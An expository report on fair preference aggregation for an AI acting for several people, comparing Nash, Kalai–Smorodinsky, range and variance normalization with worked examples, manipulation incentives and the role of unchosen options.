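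This version can still produce ties. If the AI could hold back half of Cleo's benefit, the outcome (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would have the same smallest fraction as (0.5, 0.5, 1), although the second is better for Cleo and no worse for the others. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, breaks such ties by comparing the second-smallest fractions, then the third-smallest, and so on. This rule is efficient for any number of people. Like the ordering usually associated with Rawls, it puts the worst off first, but it measures how well off people are by the fraction of their ideal gain they receive.

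Imai's rule avoids Roth's theorem by satisfying only a weaker monotonicity axiom. Under this axiom, as stated in Driesen's *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (2016), new options can't hurt a person if the combinations of utilities available to everyone else stay the same. For two people, this is equivalent to the original axiom. The weaker axiom doesn't protect Cleo, because the larger problem allows Ana and Ben to get 1 each if she gets nothing, which was impossible before. Her utility can therefore fall from 1 to 2/3, even though the group has more options and nobody's ideal has changed.

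In larger groups, if one person takes their share and leaves, applying the solution again can also change what the others get. Suppose Ana needs time on one machine, Cleo needs time on another, and Ben's work ties up both machines at once. Each of them could use up to a full day and values every hour equally. The solution gives everyone half a day. If Ana leaves with her half, Ben can get at most half a day, but Cleo could still get a whole day. Applying the solution again to the two of them gives Ben a third of a day and Cleo two thirds.

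Nash's solution never changes in this way when someone leaves. Driesen argues that the change is reasonable if people's ideals matter to the negotiation, because Ana's departure weakens Ben's position relative to Cleo's. Driesen therefore requires two people's shares to stay the same only when their ideals change in the same proportion. This defense is more convincing for negotiators than for an arbitrator, who would have to explain to Ben why he should get less because Ana left, when he and Cleo could keep what they had.

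### Equal fractions or the highest total

For Ana and Ben, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution differs little from relative utilitarianism. It gives them a total of about 1.09 on the 0-to-1 scale, just below Q's 1.1.

Nalebuff has an example in which the gap is much wider. Abe and Bea are dividing a serving of broccoli. Bea would like all of it, but Abe is full after two thirds. Each of them values every mouthful equally until they have had enough, and neither gets anything without an agreement. The rules lead to these fractions of each person's ideal:

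| Rule | Abe | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarianism | 100% | 33% |
| Nash's solution | 75% | 50% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 60% | 60% |

Abe needs less broccoli than Bea to reach his maximum score, so a mouthful adds 1.5 times as much to his score as to hers. Relative utilitarianism therefore gives him broccoli until he is full. Nash's solution gives each of them half the serving. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the serving in proportion to how much they want, so Bea gets 60% and Abe gets 40%.

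The two rules also rank lotteries differently. Relative utilitarianism ranks P for certain and a coin toss between P and R equally, since the total is 1 either way. The smallest-fraction test ranks the coin toss higher, because the toss gives Ana and Ben each half of their ideal, whereas P gives Ben nothing.

Many people would agree that the coin toss is fairer. But P and R are equally good by this test, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence condition then requires any mixture of them to be equally good. So someone who ranks options by the smallest fraction has to reject the premise of Harsanyi's theorem that the group's ranking should satisfy the conditions for expected utility.

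People's attitudes to risk affect the outcome under both rules. Kıbrıs describes a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the country's tariff on imports from the EU, which can range from 0 to 1. The EU's utility from a tariff of t is 1 − t, and failure to agree is worth 0 to both. If the candidate's utility is t, both Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution set the tariff at 0.5. If the candidate is more cautious, with utility √t, the tariff falls to about 0.38 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and 0.33 under Nash's. It would be 0.25 under relative utilitarianism. Kıbrıs cites a general theorem from 1981 that people do better when their opponent becomes more cautious, under both bargaining solutions. Ana would therefore have a reason to seem less cautious than she is when describing her choices between gambles.

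### Equal gains and equal sacrifices

If utilities were already comparable, it might seem fairer to give people equal gains than equal fractions of their ideals. In the original example these are the same, because both people's ideals are 10. But if we multiply Ben's utilities by 10, equal gains would give each person 9.26, which is nearly all of Ana's ideal of 10 but less than a tenth of Ben's ideal of 100.

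We could also equalize how much each person gives up compared with their ideal. On Ben's inflated scale, this leaves Ana with 1.07 and Ben with 91.07, each 8.93 short of their ideal. Equalizing sacrifices therefore favors the person with the larger numbers, while equalizing gains favors the person with the smaller ones.

Nalebuff ran into this problem while negotiating how to split $5 million in savings with a company 2,000 times the size of his own. The larger company argued that it needed 80% of the savings for both sides to benefit equally, because money mattered so little to it. Nalebuff's side replied that, for the same reason, the larger company could easily give up 80%.

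Experiments haven't settled which argument people find more persuasive. Nalebuff cites a 1974 study by Nydegger and Owen in which participants divided tokens worth more to one of them than to the other and ended up closer to equal sacrifices. But in data Roth and Malouf published in 1979, eight of nine agreements were at or near equal gains.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same whether we measure gains or sacrifices. Ana and Ben each get 54.5% of their largest possible gain, so they each give up 45.5% of it. Nash's solution depends on which we measure. When Nalebuff applies Nash's axioms to sacrifices instead of gains, Abe gets 50% of his ideal and Bea gets 67%, rather than 75% and 50%.

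Relative utilitarianism has the property too, because the outcome with the highest total gain also has the lowest total sacrifice. Nalebuff shows that if a rule satisfies slightly weakened versions of Nash's axioms and gives the same answer for gains and sacrifices, its choice must lie between these two solutions. Choosing between them requires a further axiom, and Nalebuff offers one for each.

*Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2011) gives a different argument for equal fractions. Suppose an arbitrator can't decide between equal gains and equal sacrifices, but wants each person to get at least the smaller of the two amounts those principles would give them. With Ben's inflated numbers, that means at least 1.07 for Ana and 9.26 for Ben, which rules out very little. But if the arbitrator also wants the result not to depend on the units, only the Kalai–Smorodinsky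 solution qualifies. If we rescale the utilities so that both people have the same largest possible gain, equal gains and equal sacrifices both give the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so the arbitrator has to choose it. Since the result can't depend on the units, the arbitrator must choose the same outcome in the original units. For three or more people, Rachmilevitch found that no scale-invariant rule meets the arbitrator's requirement.

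Equal gains and equal fractions belong to a family of rules. If Ben's largest possible gain is k times Ana's, each rule makes his actual gain k^p times hers, for some fixed p. Setting p to 0 gives equal gains, and setting it to 1 gives equal fractions. With Ben's inflated numbers, k is 10, so setting p to 1/2 gives Ana 7.98 and Ben 25.2, about 3.2 times as much. A higher p gives more weight to each person's largest possible gain. Only p = 1 makes the units irrelevant, because multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 then multiplies his gain by exactly 10.

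### Can an unattainable point guide a fair division?

Either Ana or Ben can bring about the disagreement point by refusing to agree, but no policy gives them the ideal point, (10, 10). One might therefore wonder why the ideal point should affect what they get. Nalebuff accepts that it is generally not feasible, but calls it "a beacon and a boundary", since people judge an offer partly by how far it falls short of what they hoped for.

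The objection is weaker than it looks, because the rule uses the ideal point only as two separate numbers, the most Ana could get and the most Ben could get, each attainable on its own. We can say that Q gives Ana 60% of the most she could get without supposing that Ben could get his maximum at the same time. Range normalization uses the same two numbers in the same way.

A family of rules that Kıbrıs attributes to Yu picks the feasible point closest to the ideal point. With ordinary straight-line distance, Ana gets about 5.90 and Ben 5.08. This use of the ideal point is more open to criticism because the results depend on the units. Stretching Ben's axis changes which point is closest.

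Even if using the ideal point makes sense, it doesn't follow that a higher ideal should entitle someone to more. Driesen follows Luce and Raiffa in holding that people's highest hopes affect how they bargain, and therefore what they agree on. That may be a good prediction about negotiators, but an AI deciding on behalf of Ana and Ben is closer to Raiffa's arbitrator, who needs a reason to reward high hopes as well as evidence that people have them. Monotonicity and the equal treatment of gains and sacrifices provide some reason. But one extreme policy, which the AI might never follow, can raise Ana's ideal and so reduce Ben's utility.

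## How options that are never chosen change the result

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that options nobody chooses make no difference to the choice. Suppose a rule picks Q from a list of options. If we delete some of the other options, the rule must still pick Q. If we add options, it must pick either Q or one of the additions. Nash's solution meets this requirement as long as the fallback stays the same. Relative utilitarianism and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution both violate it, though different kinds of options cause the violations.

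### A policy that nobody wants

Suppose the AI could follow a fourth policy, Z, which is worth 0 to Ana and −40 to Ben. Ben prefers every other policy to Z, and Ana likes it no better than R, her worst, so there is no reason to follow it. But Z is now Ben's worst option. His range grows from 10 to 50, and the scores become:

| | P | Q | R | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
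| Total | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

P replaces Q as the best policy. Ben's utility drops from 5 to 0 because the list includes something he dreads.

Z could be much less bad and still change the result. If Z is worth −z to Ben, his range is 10 + z. Moving from Q to P raises Ana's score by 0.4 and lowers Ben's by 5/(10 + z). Without Z, Ben loses 0.5, which is more than Ana gains, so Q wins. With Z, his loss falls below 0.4 when 10 + z exceeds 12.5, so P wins once Z is worth less than −2.5 to him. If Ana disliked Z and Ben valued it at 0, R would replace Q once Z was worth less than −2 to her. If both valued Z at −40, Q would win again, but only by 1.82 to 1.8.

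A person who dreads an outcome therefore gets less weight in the decision. With Z at −40, a unit of Ben's utility counts for a fifth as much as a unit of Ana's. This happens because the 0-to-1 scale treats giving Ana her best outcome and Ben his worst as just as good as the reverse. Before Z was added, that made P and R equally good. Now it makes R only as good as an imaginary policy worth 10 to Ana and −40 to Ben. This is hard to accept if Z would leave Ben in constant pain while R would merely disappoint Ana.

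*Quantifying Inefficiency* recounts that Arrow noticed the problem in 1951 and called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory". The paper proposes measuring each person's range only over the efficient options. Z is not efficient, so Ben's range would go back to 10 and Q would win. But this fix would not work if Z were worth 11 to Ana instead of 0, because Z would then be her best option and therefore efficient. Ben's range would be 50 again, and P would beat Q by about 1.71 to 1.45.

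### When a person's ideal shrinks

Z has no effect on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because it changes neither the fallback nor the most that Ana or Ben could get. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Roth showed in 1977 that the solution satisfies a limited form of independence, under which unchosen options don't matter as long as the disagreement point and the ideal point stay the same.

A problem arises when an option that sets someone's ideal disappears. Suppose R is no longer available, but the AI can now follow a policy worth 4.8 to Ana and 6 to Ben. A lottery with an 80% chance of Q and a 20% chance of R already gave them those utilities, so the new policy adds no new pair of utilities. The old agreement, worth about 5.45 to each, is still feasible as a mixture of Q and the new policy.

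But Ben's ideal has fallen from 10 to 6, so 5.45 is now 91% of the most he could get and still only 55% of the most Ana could get. To equalize these fractions, the AI has to follow Q with probability 0.81 and P otherwise. Ana then gets about 6.76 and Ben about 4.05, or 67.6% of each person's ideal. Nash's solution is Q both before and after the change.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* accepts such effects, arguing in its discussion of relative utilitarianism that what is fair can depend on which options are available. It borrows an example from Sen, in which a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. The second apple matters because it changes what taking the first one means.

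One could make a similar argument about R. While R was available, Ana and Ben made equal sacrifices at 5.45, but once it is gone, Ana's is much larger. This argument will persuade people who already think sacrifices should be measured from each person's ideal. To anyone else, Ben seems to have lost twice, because he has lost his favorite policy and, as a result, also gets less from the policies that remain.

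### Do we need other options to measure strength?

Defenders of relative utilitarianism reply that some violation of independence is unavoidable. Arrow's version of the condition, which concerns changes in people's preferences with the options held fixed, is very restrictive. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) gives an example with two people and three options. The first person's scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the second person's are 1/3, 1 and 0, so the first option wins. If the first person's score for the second option rises to 1/2, the second option wins by 1.5 to 1.33. This switch violates Arrow's condition because both people still rank those two options as they did before. Yet the first person now minds the second option much less, which seems a good reason to choose it.

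Dhillon and Mertens argue that we can't measure strength of preference without further options. Their argument comes from a passage in Arrow's book. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, finds the same idea in Arrow's 1967 remark that irrelevant alternatives "may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons".

In *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022), the economist David Pearce calls imposing Arrow's condition on ethical decisions "an unfortunate idea." *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* develops an example of his in which a planner has to choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer x, which gives them 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that y would cure. If we scale the children's utilities using x and y alone, x wins by 4 to 1.

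We can now add four options that are possible but not currently available. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys. Having one toy fewer hardly matters compared with dying, so y scores almost 1 for all five children. Since x scores 1 for four of them and 0 for the fifth, y wins by nearly 5 to 4.

This is a strong argument for letting unavailable options count, but the result depends on which ones we add. If we leave out one of the four, one child has no outcome worse than y, so y scores 0 for that child. Then y's total falls to just under 4, and x wins again. The example works because the bottom of each child's scale is that child's own death, and we already believe that these deaths are about equally bad.

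When we include Z, we learn that the gap between P and R is a fifth of the gap between Z and R for Ben. But we can't conclude from this that he cares less than Ana about the choice between P and R, unless we have some other reason to think that Z is as bad for Ben as R is for Ana. Arrow's passage explains why some further options have to count, but not why the worst option on the list should be one of them.

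Dhillon and Mertens have an answer to the sudden switch from Q to P. *Quantifying Inefficiency* points out that they assume the set of alternatives is broad enough to include the best and worst that each person could ever face. If so, Z was in the set from the start, and nothing changes when the AI becomes able to follow it. This makes the decisions consistent, but it also means that P was the right choice even when Z wasn't available, because Ben's dread of Z always counts against him.

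Scholars also dispute whether the rule compares people's utilities at all. Dhillon and Mertens present their theorem as proof that social choice can do without such comparisons. Baccelli replies that the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale already allows some of them. The gap between Q and R is 60% of the gap between P and R for Ana and 50% for Ben, and these percentages stay the same whatever units we use. Relaxing independence allows a rule to use them. In Baccelli's formulation, relative utilitarianism still satisfies a weaker condition. Under this condition, the ranking of two options can depend only on people's utilities for those options and on the distance between each person's best and worst outcomes, which Z changes for Ben.

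### Narrow and broad normalization

This report has not yet specified which options to use when finding each person's best and worst outcomes. In Sen's terminology, narrow normalization rescales people's utilities for each decision, using only the options available in that decision, while broad normalization uses one scale for all the decisions the group might face.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* shows that each form results from giving up part of Arrow's framework. The paper separates two conditions that discussions of independence often run together:

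- The ranking of the options on a menu shouldn't depend on people's preferences about options that are not on it.
- Removing an option from the menu shouldn't change the ranking of those that remain.

No rule can satisfy both conditions if it also treats people alike, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks lotteries according to the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Weakening the condition about removing options leads to narrow normalization, and weakening the one about preferences off the menu leads to broad normalization. The weakened conditions still apply to any option that each person finds exactly as good as some lottery over the others. They don't apply to Z, because Ben finds every other option better. Both theorems require at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n people, which is eight for Ana and Ben.

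Narrow normalization can send a group round in circles. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have the following utilities for three new policies:

| | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Ben | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Cleo | 5 | 10 | 0 |

When only two policies are on the menu, each person's preferred policy scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the decision goes to the majority:

1. Between F and G, Ana and Cleo prefer G, so G wins.
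2. Between G and H, Ana and Ben prefer H, so H wins.
3. Between H and F, Ben and Cleo prefer F, so F wins.

Whoever arranges the menus can therefore bring about any of the three policies. If they offer G and H first, H wins, but it then loses to F. Starting with H and F leads to G, and starting with F and G leads to H. If we instead use each person's scale from 0 to 10 throughout, H has a total of 1.8 and the other two have 1.5 each, so H wins every choice in which it is available.

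*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that any narrow method of this general kind can produce cycles, whether it uses the range, the variance or some other statistic, because all these methods treat a menu of two options in the same way. The paper counts this as a reason to prefer the broad form, though not a decisive one. A more important reason, according to the paper, is that some decisions matter much more to one party than to another. Suppose the AI must choose between two hospitals for Ana, and Ben cares only because one is a slightly longer drive. Narrow normalization would give his preference the same weight as hers, while a broad scale could give it very little.

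The broad form averages each person's range over the menus that might come up, weighted by how likely each menu is. The paper prefers this to scaling over everything imaginable, which it rejects partly because the value of an option can depend on what else is available. Suppose Ana and Ben face only two menus, one with P, Q and R and the other with Z as well. If Z appears with probability p, Ben's average range is 10 + 40p, which exceeds 12.5 when p is more than 1/16. So if Z would appear in 10% of decisions, P would beat Q by 1 to 0.96 even when Z was unavailable. Ben's choices would be free of cycles, but his dread of Z would reduce the weight of his other preferences in every decision.

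The broad form is considerably harder to use in practice. To use the narrow form, the AI needs to know where each option lies among those at hand. To use the broad form, it also needs to know what other menus might come up, how likely they are, and what each person's best and worst outcomes would be across all of them. *Statistical normalization methods* concedes that people will often have very little idea of this, but says that it is describing what makes a decision correct, not giving a procedure people can follow. An AI that has to act still needs such a procedure.

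Someone also has to decide which menus count. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* criticizes Yves Sprumont's 2019 theory for not specifying which outcomes are relevant, because a planner could then justify almost any decision by choosing the right set. The paper's own broad rule takes the set of possible alternatives as given, so a milder form of the same criticism seems to apply to it.

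A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post about the related problem of weighing moral theories, objected that scaling by the best and worst outcomes lets very remote possibilities determine what we do, and suggested treating a dollar as equally valuable on everyone's scale instead. That would tie the scale to things people trade, but anyone who hardly cared about money would get an enormous weight. The author replied that a dollar captures only small changes near the present situation, whereas the best and worst policies reflect a person's preferences as a whole.

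### Exaggeration, threats and hidden fears

If unchosen options affect the result, people have a reason to misreport how much they value them. A person gains nothing by inflating all their utilities, but can gain by changing the position of one option relative to the others.

With Z on the list, Ben can't make Q win by moderately overstating its value. If he claimed that Q was as good as R, its total would be 1.6, still less than P's 1.8. To make Q win this way, he would have to claim that it was worth more than about 26.7, over two and a half times as much as R. But if he said that Z was no worse than P, his range would shrink to 10 and Q would win. He could also exaggerate his dislike of P. If he valued it at less than −15, Q would win with Z still on the list. Under relative utilitarianism, people can gain by exaggerating their dislike of options that might otherwise be chosen and understating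 their dislike of the rest.

Hiding a fear can be dangerous, though. If a policy the AI might really follow carried a small risk of Z, Ben would want the AI to know how bad Z was.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ana a reason to understate how much she values the compromise, Q. If she says that Q is worth only 5.1 to her, the AI has to follow Q with probability 0.99 instead of 0.91 to equalize the reported fractions. Her true utility rises from 5.45 to 5.94, and Ben's falls from 5.45 to 5.05. But if she reports a value below 5, Q will look worse than a coin toss between P and R, and the AI will use the coin toss, which gives her only 5.

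People might also try to change the list of policies. If Ana can propose policies for the AI to consider, she gains by proposing Z, even though she doesn't want it carried out. Ben can respond by proposing something that Ana dreads. In the example, Q wins only if Ben's range is between about 0.83 and 1.25 times Ana's, so each of them has a reason to keep looking for something worse to threaten the other with. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* warns that using the worst case invites extortion for this reason. A later section considers other lower anchors. Another commenter there pointed out that an adversary could exploit any method that relies on listing policies. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, adding Z would not help Ana, but replacing R as described above would.

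The post also states that no reasonable way of combining utilities is immune to lying or independent of irrelevant alternatives. Nash's solution is an exception to the claim about independence, but only because it always measures gains from the fallback, which is an outcome nobody chooses.

Lying about utilities doesn't always produce chaotic results. In *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, Sobel (2001) studied a game in which people divide a stock of goods. Each person reports a utility function, true or false, and relative utilitarianism determines the division from the reports. The functions must be increasing, so that more is always better, and concave, so that each extra amount adds no more utility than the one before. The game is in equilibrium when nobody can gain by changing only their own report.

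Sobel compared these equilibria with a market in which everyone has the same amount of artificial money and prices adjust until demand equals supply. If nobody in this market can ask for more of a good than exists, every division it could produce from people's true preferences is also an equilibrium outcome of the reporting game. Under further conditions, these are the only equilibrium outcomes in which nobody randomizes their report.

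We can apply this to the piano and the bicycle if Ana and Ben can share each by the hour. Suppose they have one token each and each good costs one token. Ana values the piano at 6 and the bicycle at 4, so she buys the piano. Ben values the two equally and is content with the bicycle. The result is Q, so Q can still be the result even if both report strategically.

Sobel's result is reassuring about one kind of lie, which is misreporting how much one values outcomes between the best and the worst. It concerns the division of goods, where everyone's best outcome is getting everything, everyone's worst is getting nothing, and no permitted report can change that. Nobody can invent a Z or conceal one, so the result offers little reassurance when the AI's policies include outcomes that are much worse for some people than getting nothing.

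The same incentives arise when researchers train AI systems on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and developers use the comparisons to adjust the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes that these people care about how the final system behaves and may misreport their preferences to influence it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) looks for methods under which nobody can gain by lying. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which the AI picks one person at random and does what that person likes best. Ana and Ben then have no reason to lie, and adding Z makes no difference. But the method chooses P or R with equal probability, which is worse for Ana than Q and no better for Ben.

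## Normalizing by variance instead of by the extremes

Range normalization looks at only two options per person, so one policy that nobody wants, such as Z, can change the weight of all of someone's preferences. Variance normalization uses every option. The variance of a person's utilities is the average squared distance from their mean, and the method rescales the utilities so that everyone has the same variance. The simplest way to do this is to replace each utility u with

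(u − mean) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If we count P, Q and R equally, Ana's mean is 5.33 and her standard deviation is 4.11, while Ben's are 5 and 4.08. The scores are:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.136 | 0.162 | −1.298 |
| Ben | −1.225 | 0 | 1.225 |
| Total | −0.089 | 0.162 | −0.073 |

Q wins again. Subtracting the mean centers the scores on zero, but only the division affects the decision.

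William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord propose this method and two others in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. One equalizes the mean absolute difference, the average gap between two options picked at random. The other equalizes the mean absolute deviation from the median, the average gap between an option and the person's median. Neither squares the gaps, so a single extreme option has less effect than it does on variance. The table shows how much a unit of Ben's utility counts relative to a unit of Ana's under each method, with and without Z (worth 0 to Ana and −40 to Ben).

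| Method | Without Z | With Z |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 0.20 |
| Variance | 1.01 | 0.21 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1 | 0.23 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 1 | 0.29 |

As before, Q can win only if this number is at least 0.8, so adding Z makes P win under all four methods. Using every option gives Ben little protection when Z makes up a quarter of the list. The result would change if Z counted for less, and deciding how much each option should count is the main difficulty with variance normalization.

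### Sophie and the murderer at the door

The first argument is an objection to range normalization. In its example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that sorts actions into permissible and forbidden, and forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

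Range normalization makes the gap between lying and telling the truth under absolutism as large as the gap between the best and worst possible worlds under utilitarianism. If saving a family of four is worth four happy lives, it makes up 4 parts in 20 billion of the utilitarian range. After we multiply by Sophie's credences, the case against lying counts for 0.01 and the case for saving her family counts for about 0.0000000002. Range normalization therefore implies that she should tell the murderer the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%, which the authors find incredible.

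Variance normalization reduces the influence of absolutism here. A theory's standard deviation is large relative to its range if the theory sorts options into two distant groups, and small if it places most options near the middle.

But the size of the reduction depends on the other options on the list. Suppose that half of all options break the absolutist rule. Lying is then two standard deviations worse than not lying on that theory, or 0.02 after we multiply by Sophie's credence. Saving her family outweighs this only if the standard deviation on the utilitarian theory is below 198 lives. Even if every ordinary option had a value of zero, options as bad as ten billion lives of agony would raise it above 198 if their combined probability exceeded about 4 in 10^16. So under variance normalization, Sophie may lie only if global catastrophes make up almost none of the options. With the mean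 absolute difference, the limit on their probability would be about 1 in 100 million.

Another test is to reverse a person's preferences. If Ana's were reversed, her utilities for P, Q and R would become 0, 4 and 10. It is hard to see why this should change her weight, and it doesn't under range or variance normalization. Under Sen's scale, however, we would divide her utilities by 14 instead of 16. *Statistical normalization methods* rejects Sen's scale for this reason, and also rejects scaling from the mean to the best option, which the next section discusses.

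### Distance from indifference

Someone who is indifferent among all the options has no influence on a sum of utilities. The paper therefore proposes to measure a person's influence by how far their utilities are from indifference. We can plot Ana's utilities as the point (10, 6, 0), with one axis for each policy. Complete indifference corresponds to the line of points (c, c, c). To give everyone equal influence, the paper scales their utilities so that each person's point is the same distance from this line.

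How far Ana is from the line depends on how we measure distance:

- Straight-line (Euclidean) distance: the squared distance from Ana's point to (c, c, c) is the sum of (u − c)² over the options. Its derivative is zero when c is the mean. The squared distance is then the number of options times the variance, so equal distances mean equal variances.
- Maximum distance: here we count only the largest gap between u and c. That gap is smallest when c is halfway between the best and worst utilities, and it then equals half the range. Equal distances mean equal ranges.
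- Total distance: if we add up the gaps without squaring them, the sum is smallest when c is the median. Equal distances mean equal mean absolute deviations from the median.

For Ana, these distances are 7.12, 5 and 10. The argument rules out Sen's scale, but it leaves range normalization in the running.

The authors prefer straight-line distance because it is the only one of these measures that treats all directions in the space alike, though they concede that it isn't obviously correct. A direction is a pattern of changes in utility, such as P becoming better for Ana while Q becomes worse. I see no reason of fairness to treat all such patterns alike.

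### The chance of making a difference

The paper's second argument is based on voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election when nothing is known about the other votes. Suppose a large group has already added up its members' utilities, and Ana then joins with a very small weight. She can change the group's choice between two policies only if their totals were almost tied, and the largest margin she can overcome is proportional to the gap between her own utilities for the two policies. She is therefore 2.5 times as likely to change a choice between P and R, where her gap is 10, as one between P and Q, where it is 4. Averaging her gaps over all pairs gives the mean absolute difference, so equalizing that statistic across people gives everyone the same chance of changing the group's choice.

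However, people also care how much they gain when they tip a decision. Ana gains 10 if she replaces R with P and only 4 if she replaces Q with P. Her expected benefit from each pair is proportional to her chance of tipping the decision multiplied by her gain, and therefore to the square of the utility gap between the two options. The average squared gap between two options picked at random is twice the variance. If we measure everyone's benefit in the units the group uses to add up utilities, people can have equal expected benefits only if their utilities have equal variances.

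This argument gives a reason to square the gaps, which the argument from distance did not. But the proof assumes that we know nothing about what the group's totals will be, and that each option is equally likely to win. Real groups are less symmetrical than this, and if nine tenths of a town share Ana's preferences, one more person like her will hardly ever change a decision, whatever her variance. The proof also assumes a very small weight, whereas Ana and Ben each have half the total weight in their decision.

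### From moral theories to people

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord mostly compare moral theories, but their arguments also apply to people, with equal weights in place of credences. The appeal to fairness is, if anything, stronger for people, because one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) acknowledge in *Moral Uncertainty*.

Sophie's problem has a milder counterpart among people. Suppose an AI will face 100 yes-or-no questions. Ben cares about only one of them. Everyone else cares equally about all 100 and disagrees with Ben about his. Under range normalization, Ben's question is worth 1 on his scale and 0.01 on everybody else's, so outvoting him takes more than 100 people. Now suppose we normalize by variance instead, counting every possible set of answers equally. Ben's standard deviation is half of what his question is worth to him, and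 everyone else's is five times what a question is worth to them. His question is then worth 2 on his scale and 0.2 on theirs, so 11 people can outvote him. Ben still has far more influence over this question than anyone else, but none over the other 99.

People can also lie about their preferences. *Moral Uncertainty* sets this problem aside because a theory's implications can't be concealed, but we can't do the same for Ana and Ben. Variance normalization does penalize some exaggeration. If Ben claims that Q is as good as R, range normalization raises Q's score from 0.5 to 1 and leaves the gap between P and R unchanged. Variance normalization shrinks that gap from 2.45 to 2.12, because the claim raises his standard deviation from 4.08 to 4.71. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong reports that Cotton-Barratt found variance normalization resistant to lying in some circumstances,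 when the liar doesn't know the other utilities. Two people who know each other well may not meet that condition.

### How much should each option count?

Computing a mean or a variance requires a reference distribution, which assigns a probability to each option. So far the options have counted equally. Suppose instead that Z has probability ε and that P, Q and R share the rest equally. Ben's variance is then

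16.67 + 2,008ε − 2,025ε²

and Ana's stays close to 17 while ε is small. Q wins only if Ana's standard deviation is at least 0.8 times Ben's, which requires ε to be below about 0.5%.

| Probability of Z | Weight of Ben's unit relative to Ana's | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | Q |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | Q |
| 0.5% | 0.80 (just below) | P |
| 1% | 0.68 | P |
| 25% | 0.21 | P |

Unlike range normalization, variance normalization can therefore discount an outlandish policy. But someone has to decide whether to give Z a probability of 0.1% or 1%, and that choice determines whether Ben gets 5 or 0.

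Armstrong uses the uniform distribution, which counts every policy equally, when the number of policies is finite and no other distribution is available. But a policy picked at random does something arbitrary in every situation, so this distribution gives most of its weight to erratic behavior that no one would consider.

*Statistical normalization methods* prefers a fixed prior, the probabilities the decision-maker would assign to options before learning anything about the world. Current probabilities would change as the decision-maker learned more and made choices, and the scales would change with them. The decision-maker might then have to choose an option knowing that, once they had chosen it, they would wish they had picked another.

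Ana and Ben may have different priors, and the method needs a single one. The authors reply that this is no additional problem, because anyone who adds up utilities already needs one set of probabilities. They cite John Broome's argument that, when people disagree about probabilities, a group's preferences can't be coherent and also respect everything its members agree on. The reply is fair for the probabilities of events, but it helps less with the probabilities of policies, because an AI's developer could choose a prior that produces a favored result.

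A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested picking a theory at random and using the policy it favors. For people, this means picking a person at random and using that person's favorite option. P and R then have probability 1/2 each, both standard deviations are 5, and Q wins. Z has no effect because it is nobody's favorite. With two people, this method treats Ana's loss from getting Ben's favorite as equal to Ben's loss from getting hers. The method still fails if Z is worth 11 to Ana, because Z is then her favorite. A unit of Ben's utility would count 0.22 times as much as a unit of hers, and P would win.

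Another comment on the post points out that variance does have a practical advantage, because an AI can estimate it by sampling. If someone cares equally about all 100 yes-or-no questions, a thousand random sets of answers would usually give an estimate of that person's standard deviation within 5% of the true value. The best of the thousand would get only about 66 of the 100 answers right, so it would be a poor estimate of the top of the range.

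Sampling is less reliable for rare disasters. If Z has a probability of 0.5%, a sample of 100 policies will contain no Z about 61% of the time, in which case Q will win. Otherwise the sample will usually contain enough of Z for P to win.

### Duplicates and irrelevant facts

Armstrong worked with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord to compare these methods, and writes that in a certain sense the work failed, because no method was better than the others in every way. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* applies three tests to an agent's policies, and only range normalization, which Armstrong calls the "dumbest" method, passes all three.

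Variance normalization passes one of the three tests, the mirror-image test described above, but fails the other two, which concern duplicate policies and irrelevant facts.

Listing the same option twice can change which policy wins under variance normalization. Suppose we replace Z with a milder version that is worth 0 to Ana and −4 to Ben, and count all four policies equally. A unit of Ben's utility then counts for 0.81 as much as a unit of Ana's, and Q narrowly wins. Now suppose the AI could carry out the milder policy in two ways that differ only in the font of a report. Counting these as separate policies raises Ben's variance from 27.7 to 29.4 and lowers Ana's from 18 to 17. Ben's relative weight drops to 0.76, and P wins. Range normalization picks P either way, because a duplicate can't change anyone's best or worst outcome.

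MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord respond that the reference distribution should measure the size of an option, so that splitting an option also splits its probability. If the two versions of Z each had a probability of 1/8, both variances would stay the same and Q would still win.

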